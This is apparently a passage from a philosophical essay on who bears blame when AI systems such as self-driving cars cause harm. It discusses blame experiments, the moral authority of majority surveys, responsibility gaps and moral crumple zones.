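A later set of experiments, *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), measured who gets the owner's share of the blame. Participants compared harm caused by human drivers with identical harm caused by self-driving cars, and harm caused by soldiers with harm caused by robots sent in their place. They blamed the users of the machines less than the people who had acted themselves. When users were less involved, or knew less about the programming that had led to the harm, participants shifted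 blame to manufacturers and the technology company's executives. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed amount of blame among them.

On this evidence, the company would struggle to avoid blame. Its passenger didn't steer and probably knew nothing about the survey, and both facts would push blame towards the company. The defence relies on people imagining an ordinary driver with a second to react, but there is no such driver in the car.

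In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned blame to a vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they blamed the user little and the manufacturer and the government a lot. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe. A government that had told the company how its cars must treat pedestrians might therefore share the blame with the company, but if the company had followed a survey instead, the public would have no comparable party to hold responsible.

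Some people still blame the user when the machine is in control. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), undergraduates chose whom to blame from six parties, including the programmer and the manufacturer, and 37.4% blamed the driver even when the car was fully automated. Perhaps some of them thought that anyone who gets into a driverless car accepts responsibility for what it does.

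People who work on self-driving cars are often quicker to think of the designers. Of the 46 experts interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’*, 16 said without being asked that a self-driving car doesn't really make its own fatal decisions. One said they are "made by the designers of the AI". If Chen and Xie are right that mentioning engineers makes people stricter, an expert witness who tells a jury that designers make these decisions could hurt the developer's case.

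### Blame that stops at the machine

A developer might prefer that people blame the machine itself. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a military pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI system able to make its own decisions for others. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the people involved in using it.

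Participants judged the general who sent the aircraft, not the programmers, so the experiment does not show that developers would benefit in the same way. A general who orders an attack on a factory also has much less influence over how the AI treats surrendering soldiers than the company that trained it does. But Kneer and Christen repeat a warning from the philosopher John Danaher that manufacturers could exploit this tendency by encouraging people to blame the robot. A company that says its car "decided" to stay on course may be doing this, deliberately or not.

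In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. One plausible reason is that a manager who rejects women may dislike them, while software seems to have no such motive. The airline whose hiring software copied its passengers' preference for female attendants might therefore attract less anger than Pan Am would for the same policy, even though the same men would lose out.

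The men's lawyers could respond by describing the people behind the software: the passengers who gave men lower ratings, the developer who collected those ratings and the airline that bought the result. Chen and Xie's findings suggest that this could make people stricter, although their story involved a sacrifice, not prejudice. This puts a company that relies on the typical-conduct defence in an odd position, because explaining how carefully it copied human choices also reminds people that humans chose what the machine would do.

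### An experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments varied whether a machine's rule came from a majority survey, and no published experiment seems to have done so. In mock trials, people judged doctors and financial advisers more leniently for conventional choices, which suggests that majority support might help the company. But Chen and Xie's results suggest that any explanation of how the company programmed its cars might hurt it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

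An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same account of the pedestrian's crash and changing only the origin of the choice to stay on course:

| Version | Origin of the choice |
|---|---|
| Driver | A human driver chose in the last second |
| Engineers alone | Engineers relied on their own judgment |
| Agreement | Engineers relied on their own judgment, and a later survey found that most people agree |
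| Survey | Engineers followed a survey in which most people favoured this choice |
| Ethicists | Engineers followed the advice of a panel of ethicists |

Under the typical-conduct defence, blame should fall once participants learn that most people agree with the machine's choice, even if the company never consulted the public. Comparing "agreement" with "engineers alone" would test this. If blame falls only in the "survey" version, people are giving the company credit for consulting the public, and a developer whose system happened to match the majority would be blamed just as much. If consulting a panel of ethicists lowers blame as much as the survey does, people are giving credit for seeking any outside advice. Comparing "survey" with "driver" would show whether people forgive the company as much as they forgive the ordinary person it claims to resemble.

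Participants should rate the blame of the company, its engineers, the car and the passenger separately, then divide 100 points of blame among them. They should also answer a separate question about whether the company ought to pay. The size of the majority should vary, since 90% support may be persuasive where 55% is not. Half the participants should be told that the company considered a $60 backup brake and left it out. If majority support reduces blame only among those who don't hear about the brake, the defence would stop working once the pedestrian's lawyer mentioned the brake.

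The experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose blame ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two versions. The number of people needed in each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 5² ≈ 565,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Five versions would take about 2,800 people, and testing whether the brake or the size of the majority changes the effect would take several times more. That is affordable for a company about to put thousands of cars on the road, especially one that has already paid for a survey.

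## Does majority agreement justify the harm to the person who suffers it?

Even if that experiment showed that people blame a company less when it follows a survey, those people might be mistaken. A court's ruling on liability would not settle whether the company wronged the injured pedestrian either. The company's moral argument is that it was right for the car to stay on course because most people think it should.

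This argument moves from a description of people's opinions to a moral claim, so it needs a premise connecting the two. Researchers sometimes leave that premise out. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to Sütfeld and colleagues' argument that because human moral judgments depend on context, there is good reason to program cars to follow those judgments.

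The missing premise might be that the majority is likely to be right, that it has the authority to decide, that following it is fair, or that the people at risk consented. Authority or consent would show only that the company was entitled to make the choice, not that it was right.

### Is the majority likely to be right?

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that could help the company only if people tend to be right about crashes like this one. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 1,001 people has a 55% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. The company would first have to show that people do tend to be right, and it can't show that by counting their answers.

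In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) discuss a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The mean guess came very close, and somebody could check it by weighing the ox. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way. That may go too far, since people who argued about slavery seem to have been arguing about a question with a right answer. But we have no comparable way to check the average answer to a moral question.

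Moral mistakes also tend to spread through whole societies, whereas Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that almost everyone once held some of the beliefs about women and heretics that now count as plain prejudice. Talat and colleagues give a current example, which is that most people in some parts of Europe are hostile to Roma people.

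A majority can also depend on which options a survey offers. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars, discusses an experiment by Bigman and Gray that let people treat both sides equally instead of choosing whom to save. With that option, the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

It is less clear whether people still prefer to save more lives when they can choose equal treatment. The book reports that 81.6% of participants did, but Hölzer checked the experiment's supplementary data and thinks that the book swapped two figures and that 81.6% actually chose equal treatment. However, in an intensive-care study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, participants could toss a coin instead of choosing between one life and five, and 107 of the 109 chose to save the five.

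Savulescu and colleagues think agreement can be evidence that a moral view is correct, especially when people in very different cultures share it and nobody has traced it to a bias. The preference for saving more lives may be an example. A 55% majority in one company's survey is much weaker evidence, because nearly as many people disagreed.

### Does a survey have the authority of a vote?

A majority can have authority without being right. Someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it, and she can think the tax unjust while accepting that parliament was entitled to impose it.

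Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, accuses the Moral Machine researchers of claiming a similar authority for a survey. He breaks their argument into four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Use this to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. Presume that citizens' agreement gives moral licence for these preferences.
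4. Conclude that manufacturers have permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

Harris thinks every step of the argument fails. The third step matters most to the injured pedestrian because, in that step, other people's opinions count as permission to hurt her.

Voters know they are helping to make rules for others. They can hear the other side first, and if a law turns out badly, they can elect people who will repeal it. Visitors to the Moral Machine were only giving their opinions. Talat and colleagues say the crowdworkers who judged situations for Delphi neither controlled nor knew what the system did with their judgments. They call this approach "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part or argue.

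Respondents might have answered differently if they had known they were setting a rule, particularly one that would apply to them. In earlier research by the Moral Machine group, which Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars that save the most lives. But when participants rated how willing they were to buy such cars, on a scale from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their families and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

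Even if the company told its respondents that their answers would program real cars, they couldn't give it permission to hurt a stranger. They have no right to decide that for someone else, and the company has no such right to delegate to them. A parliament, by contrast, gets its authority over people who disagree with it from a constitution, which usually also limits what it may do to them.

Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler (2020) accept that the Moral Machine's data are useful to philosophers, but argue that basing global rules for cars on the data would violate human rights law and human dignity. This is a strong objection to choosing victims by age, sex or status, since a right to equal treatment would offer little protection if a majority could vote it away. It is a weaker objection to a rule for choosing between passengers and pedestrians, because a car whose brakes have failed has to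 put one group or the other at risk.

### Fairness, consent and the outvoted

Majority rule injures the pedestrian every time, even though the company might call its survey fair because every answer counted equally. An equal say in choosing a rule does not give people an equal share of the harm. A strict egalitarian would have the car toss a coin so that both people had the same chance of escaping, but few people would want that if the passenger faced death and the pedestrian faced broken legs.

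The philosopher John Rawls proposed a better test of fairness, which is to choose a rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how it will affect you. Someone who could be either the pedestrian or the passenger would want the car to cause the less serious injury, whichever option most respondents preferred.

The pedestrian did not consent to the rule either, since she had never heard of it when she chose to cross the road. If she had taken the survey and favoured staying on course, the company could fairly ask why she objects to a choice she endorsed. She could answer that her choice in the survey was between two injuries, and that the survey left out the $60 backup brake.

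Suppose instead that she was one of the 45% who wanted the car to swerve. The winners of an election can tell a losing voter that she had the same vote as they did, can campaign to change the law, and has rights that protect her in the meantime. The company can't tell the pedestrian that she can campaign and vote to change its software. It could say that the passenger would probably have died, that the same rule would have protected her if she had been the passenger, and that it will pay for her treatment. That is a much better answer than "most people disagreed with you", though the point about being the passenger will mean little to her if she never travels by car.

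### When there is no majority to follow

With more than two options, the company may not have a majority view to follow at all. Suppose the car could also swerve into the oncoming lane and injure another driver. The company asks 100 people to rank the three options, and they fall into three groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 people who think a car should keep to its lane, or else harm its own passenger before another driver | Stay | Wall | Oncoming lane |
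| 33 people who want the car's own passenger to bear the harm, and pedestrians to come last | Wall | Oncoming lane | Stay |
| 32 people who want the car to protect its passenger, and to hit another car before a pedestrian | Oncoming lane | Stay | Wall |

The company then compares the options two at a time:

- Staying on course beats the wall by 67 to 33.
- The wall beats the oncoming lane by 68 to 32.
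- The oncoming lane beats staying on course by 65 to 35.

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, a possibility that Condorcet also described. Whichever option the company picks, about two-thirds of the respondents would prefer one of the others.

The company could determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes, if the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining option. If the first vote is between staying on course and the wall, the oncoming lane wins overall. If it is between the wall and the oncoming lane, staying on course wins. If it is between the oncoming lane and staying on course, the wall wins. If the company asks only about staying on course and the wall, it will find a 67% majority for staying and never learn that 65% would have preferred the oncoming lane to staying.

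Cycles are probably uncommon. If every ranking were equally likely, a large population would produce a cycle among three options about 9% of the time, and real people usually agree more than random rankings would. But if the company has to break a cycle, it decides for itself who gets hurt. Baum and Slavkovik also point out that no voting procedure can have every desirable property, so whoever designs one has to decide which properties to give up.

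### What defenders of these projects claim

The Moral Machine's creators do not defend the argument that Harris attacks. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that engineers should not code the survey's preferences directly into cars. They want surveys to inform policymakers, who could use them to break a tie when experts disagree, or to predict which rules will anger the public and prepare explanations for them.

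This answers much of Harris's criticism, although some of the Moral Machine's creators also helped design the voting system based on its data. It does not support the car company, because the company did what the creators advise against.

An early version of the Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), traces Delphi's method to Rawls's 1951 "decision procedure for ethics". On its reading of Rawls, a philosopher could collect people's judgments about many situations and look for the principles behind them. The paper adds that if morality is only a construct of human beliefs, this method can produce a representative and consistent picture of the beliefs that many people share.

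But according to Savulescu and colleagues, Rawls wanted to start from the considered judgments of competent judges, not just anyone's reactions. Such judges are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their own prejudices. A crowdworker who labels a short phrase may meet none of these conditions.

Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct people's judgments about cases, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not complete both sides of that process by itself and is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. Talat and colleagues, criticising the early version, object that any system that labels actions right or wrong makes moral prescriptions, even if its creators call it descriptive. The creators' caveats seem adequate for a research experiment, but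 a company that let such a system steer a car could not claim it was only describing opinion.

Savulescu and colleagues defend a larger role for public opinion than Harris would allow. They argue that ethical theories conflict, and that the wording of a question can sway philosophers as well as the public. Ignoring the public could therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

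Their procedure starts by screening the public's answers. Researchers discard answers that depend on wording or passing moods, and where possible they compare what people say with what they do. (In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do.) Policymakers, with help from ethicists and ordinary citizens, then test the remaining preferences against the main ethical theories. Applied to three preferences from the Moral Machine and one from another study, the results look roughly like this:

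| Preference | Kantian: equal dignity | Utilitarian: most well-being | Contractualist: veil of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| More lives over fewer | Rejects | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | Rejects | Depends on how a disability affects well-being | Perhaps supports for the most severe disabilities |

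They would discard the preference for women no matter how popular it was, as the court did with the preferences of Pan Am's passengers. They would keep the preference for saving more lives, which is popular and supported by two theories.

The screening may need to be stricter than Savulescu and colleagues suggest. They consider the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same results. But that comparison only tests the effect of how the researchers presented the options, and Bigman and Gray's experiment suggests that leaving out the option to treat people equally mattered a great deal.

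Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no set method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. The pedestrian's case may involve such a preference. One person gets hurt either way, so counting lives doesn't help, and the theories could disagree about how to weigh her injuries against the passenger's. The Moral Machine data are no clearer, because visitors on average preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers but also preferred cars to stay on course.

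### When AI companies consult the public

Some AI companies have asked the public for rules more openly. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

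Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version of the constitution. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic used one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the whole public constitution for its commercial models.

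In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the company's published guidelines. It found that people mostly agreed with the guidelines. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and declined to make others.

Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, these participants knew that a company wanted their views on how its AI should behave. But Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to do with the results, and neither gave participants the power to overrule it. A company can learn from such consultation that it has missed something, and the disability principle may be an example, but the consultation doesn't entitle the company to say later that the public made the decision.

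### Would discussion or a binding vote help?

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to deciding any ethical question by adding up people's answers. He argues, as Rigley (2022) summarises in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, that combining people's uninformed beliefs does not produce "common reasoned knowledge", and that people handle moral dilemmas by reasoning and debating, not by voting. *Machine Ethics* compares the Moral Machine's approach to a school curriculum that told children to imitate the majority, which would outrage most parents.

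Talat and colleagues add that societies change their moral views through dissent. Slavery had wide support before its opponents won the argument, and a model trained on opinion from before then would have kept repeating that view.

Discussion could answer some of these objections. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and debates a question before making recommendations. The jurors could question engineers, listen to people injured by cars, and ask about the brakes. Their conclusions would probably be better informed than survey results, but the jurors would have no more authority than survey respondents over the pedestrian, who did not choose them to represent her.

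A public vote can add authority that a recommendation lacks. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens spent several weekends discussing the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Although the assembly could examine the arguments more closely than most voters could, the ban remained until voters approved its removal in a 2018 referendum.

A legislature could do something similar for self-driving cars. It could ask a citizens' jury to study brake failures, pass a law, and amend it if later crashes revealed a mistake. The pedestrian would have a vote, a representative to complain to and perhaps a court that could strike the law down. The company would also have a better defence, because it could say it had obeyed a law instead of a survey. The pedestrian could still believe the law was wrong, and she would be right if it gave her life less weight because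 she was old or poor, however many people had voted for it.

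## Does fitting an AI to the majority leave no one responsible?

A company that can't show that the majority was right, or had the authority to decide, may still deny that it made the choice. It could say that the software learned from the public's choices and that no engineer decided that a car should hit this woman. If everyone else involved can say something similar, nobody is to blame for her injuries. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

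### Control and knowledge

The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over what they did and knew the relevant facts. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and whoever operates it within that specification takes over control and responsibility. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

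Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. In conventional software, a programmer can read every instruction and correct the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If it keeps learning after the sale, the tests may no longer apply, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

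Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible by traditional standards. If the software in the company's car learned everything before the sale and changes only when the company updates it, the car is a weaker example than the lift.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control its later choices, just as parents can't control their grown children. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame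 the officer for them. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from punishment. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the victim even if nobody was at fault. But people who are harmed also tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and there may not be one. The robot lacks the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher fears that people will then pick scapegoats, or lose respect for courts that punish nobody. So the pedestrian might be fully compensated and still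 feel that someone at the company has escaped punishment.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the phrase covers four different problems:

- **Culpability:** Nobody deserves blame for a harm, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** People can't explain to one another why they acted as they did, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
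- **Public accountability:** Officials can't explain a decision to citizens, often because a private contractor built the system that made it.
- **Active responsibility:** The people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The first three gaps concern what people owe after something goes wrong, and the fourth concerns what they should do beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning existed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one seems responsible for it.

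### Who had control, and who knew?

Fitting a car to a survey involves a great many hands, but they differ in how much they controlled and what they could have known:

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondent | One answer among thousands | Perhaps not that the answers would program cars |
| Paid rater | One batch of ratings, under the developer's instructions | Often not which product would use them |
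| Developer | Survey, combining rule, training, overrides and release | What the car should do if its brakes fail, and how often it failed in tests |
| Deployer (a taxi firm) | Where the car works and how well the firm maintains it | Whatever the developer disclosed |
| User (the passenger) | Whether to get in | Very little |
| Regulator | Whether the car may use the roads | Whatever the developer disclosed, plus any tests of its own |

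Suppose 2,750 of 5,000 survey respondents chose staying on course over swerving. No single respondent changed the result, because at least 251 of those 2,750 would have had to answer differently to produce a majority for swerving. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) holds a person responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and believed that acting differently would have let them avoid responsibility for it. A respondent who thought she was helping with academic research had no such belief, so she isn't responsible for the crash, though she may still have to defend her opinion.

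Paid raters are slightly more responsible, because they accept a job and can do it badly. A rater who clicks at random to finish sooner wrongs the developer, and perhaps anyone the resulting system harms. But when a rater follows the instructions carefully, the developer who wrote those instructions is responsible for them.

The taxi firm's responsibility depends on what the developer told it. Sparrow argues that if a manufacturer clearly discloses a limitation, people who use the machine anyway take on responsibility for it. The firm might share responsibility for the steering if it knew that its cars would protect passengers at a pedestrian's expense. If the developer never told it, the firm answers mainly for its own work, such as maintaining the brakes. A passenger in a driverless taxi controls nothing after getting in, and so is in a very different position from an owner who ignored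 a brake warning.

A regulator has a lot of control because it can keep a car off the road, but it exercises that control once for a whole fleet. It would be responsible for approving a car that it knew, or should have known, was unsafe. That approval wouldn't excuse the developer, just as passing a driving test doesn't excuse a bad driver.

### How fitting could widen a gap

A company whose engineers wrote the rule "protect the passenger" would find it hard to deny having made a choice. Fitting an AI to survey answers makes denial easier. It spreads authorship of the rule over thousands of anonymous people, and it can hide the rule, because a network trained on their answers may contain no line of code that mentions passengers or pedestrians. Each party can then deny responsibility. The company can point to the public, the respondents can say they only answered a survey, the engineers can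 say the network learned the rule from the data, and the taxi firm can say it bought an approved car.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes the term "agency laundering" from Rubel and colleagues and uses it for someone who makes a decision, has a machine carry it out and claims a clean conscience. Fitting an AI to a survey adds a step to the laundering, because the company can also say that it didn't make the original decision.

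Fitting an AI to the majority may reduce its developers' ability to justify a rule more than it reduces their blame for it. Suppose the pedestrian asks an engineer why the car protected its passenger. "Because 55% of respondents chose that" explains where the rule came from but gives no reason to think the rule is good. The respondents may have had reasons, but the survey recorded only their clicks. The company could end up with a rule that nobody on its staff can defend. If a city ran the taxis, its officials would have the same trouble justifying the rule to voters.

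Fitting an AI to the majority could also weaken what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. One of their examples is a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job. An engineer who believes that the public has settled the moral question may similarly stop looking for moral problems, such as the survey's omission of a backup brake.

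### The choices the company kept

The argument against a responsibility gap is that the company had far more control than it suggests. It chose whom to survey, what to ask, how to combine the answers, which results to override and when to sell the car. Respondents answered the company's questions, and the company turned their answers into a policy.

The company also had the relevant knowledge. Its own data showed that 45% of respondents disagreed, and the Moral Machine results show that majorities sometimes favour executives over the homeless. A company that plans to override the majority when it is prejudiced has already admitted that the majority can be wrong. It is responsible for the public's answers that it decided to leave unchanged, because it kept the power to correct them.

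Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI systems "autonomous" makes people underestimate how well humans can control the risks. In her view, seemingly autonomous decisions result from data, algorithms, software engineering and the conditions in which people use the system. She thinks the real difficulty for the law is that many people contribute to the harm, which makes causation hard to trace. Better evidence can reduce this difficulty.

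Not knowing what a system does is also a poor excuse for someone who chose not to find out. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an argument that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. Similarly, a driver who shuts his eyes on a motorway can't excuse a crash by saying he didn't see the car in front. The comparison fits a developer who never checked what the network had learned, but it is unfair to one who tested thoroughly and still missed something.

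Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, go further and call the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility a "red herring". Research in cognitive science suggests that people often lack insight into their own conduct and competent control over it, yet we still hold one another responsible. If so, the company can't escape responsibility merely by showing that its control was incomplete. This doesn't settle how much control responsibility requires, though a developer has more control than a survey respondent.

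All this supports holding the company responsible, but it may still be hard to find one person inside it who deserves blame. One team might have written the survey, another chosen majority rule because it was the software's default setting, and a third tested only whether the car matched the survey. An executive might then have approved the release after reading a one-page summary. Perhaps none of them acted badly enough to deserve punishment. Danaher's gap would then remain, even though the company as a whole had plenty of control. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for their machines as military commanders answer for their troops, but he warns that this could punish people who don't deserve it. In 1946, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and didn't know about the crimes.

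### Too few people responsible, or too many?

Philosophers doubt the responsibility gap for different reasons. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard says he thinks there is no gap to bridge, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge it. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* explains that, on his view, the gap disappears once we are clear about what responsibility means. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) associates him with forward-looking responsibility, which is about correcting what went wrong. The company clearly has that kind, since it can change how all its cars behave with a single update. But the pedestrian may care more about what happened to her than about the next update.

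Königs accepts for the sake of argument that gaps may occur, and asks why they should worry us. An earlier argument by Simpson and Müller, described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, suggests why someone might not worry. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have long-standing standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care requires for AI.

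In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and delegating them to a machine can spare people the burden of choosing. A brake failure fits this argument less well than it may seem, because a company that sets its policy months in advance doesn't bear the burden of a driver with a second to react, and sparing its engineers some anguish doesn't help the pedestrian.

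Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real trouble is that too many people are responsible. By responsibility he means being answerable, which is having to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. They caused it or contributed to it.
2. They had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

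Neither condition requires fault. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

With AI, many people can be in the lorry driver's position. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and neither can escape by pointing to the other. Each person's duty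 to answer doesn't shrink because more people contributed. A large contribution may create a stronger duty to explain, but even a small contributor has one.

This accounts for the survey respondents better than counting votes does. Their contributions were tiny, but Kiener doesn't excuse people for contributing little. The respondents are not responsible because they had no duty to guard against crashes, whereas engineers, testers, executives and regulators all did.

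Kiener admits that when dozens of people are responsible, it is impractical to make them all answer and arbitrary to single out a few. The pedestrian can reasonably get around this by questioning the company first, because it coordinated the others' work and can find out who did what.

His account is more persuasive about explanation than about punishment. He suggests that a good system of answerability would leave little need for blame unless the answers revealed a fault. A sincere explanation will not satisfy someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer, although Danaher's gap would be narrower if explanations revealed the real faults.

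### Two kinds of crash

Which of these accounts is right about the company depends on whether the car did what the majority wanted.

In the pedestrian's crash, the car stayed on course, as respondents had said it should and as the company had trained it to do. Matthias's argument has almost no force here, because the car behaved exactly as its maker intended. Nor can the company say of the steering, as the lorry driver could of his driving, that it tried not to hit anyone, because it had arranged for its cars to hit a pedestrian in this situation. It has to defend that arrangement.

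The company couldn't avoid responsibility by leaving the outcome to chance, either. If its cars matched the distribution of people's answers, nobody could predict what the next car would do. But the company would still be responsible for leaving it to chance, just as people who draw lots to decide whom to hurt are responsible for drawing lots.

Suppose that no picture in the survey included a wheelchair. A car trained on the answers fails to recognise a woman in a wheelchair as a person and steers into her to avoid a dog. Nearly all the respondents would have wanted it to hit the dog instead. This is the kind of error Matthias had in mind, since no engineer chose it and perhaps nobody could have predicted it.

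Even so, an engineer could have predicted errors of this kind. Delphi, for example, disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 7% of new examples. A developer that sees such a figure knows that its system will sometimes fail to learn the majority's view, though not when. Matthias anticipates this reply. He says that a statistic about lifts in general can't rule out an error by one lift, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right that the figure doesn't show who caused a particular error, but it does show that the developer knowingly took a risk, which is often enough to make someone responsible for guarding against it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, similarly says that foreseeing failures in general helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't divide the fault among several parties.

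If the developer skipped obvious tests, such as checking how the car responds to a wheelchair, it is to blame in the ordinary way. If it tested as thoroughly as anyone reasonably could and still could not detect the error, there may be nobody to blame. Kiener's account fits that case best, because the developer would still owe the woman an explanation. Such cases probably exist, but they are much rarer than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests.

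The company can't use both excuses for the same crash. To rely on the typical-conduct defence, it has to show that the car reliably did what most people would do, which is evidence of control. To claim a responsibility gap, it has to say it could not predict or control what the car would do, which contradicts the claim that it built a car that follows the majority. In the wheelchair case, the typical-conduct defence fails anyway, because the car did something hardly anyone would approve of.

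### Blame that lands on the wrong person

People can also blame somebody who had little control, even when others had plenty. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. (She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received probation.)

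The driver was partly to blame, but attention predictably drifts when people supervise a machine that nearly always works, so a company that relies on such supervision shares the fault. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

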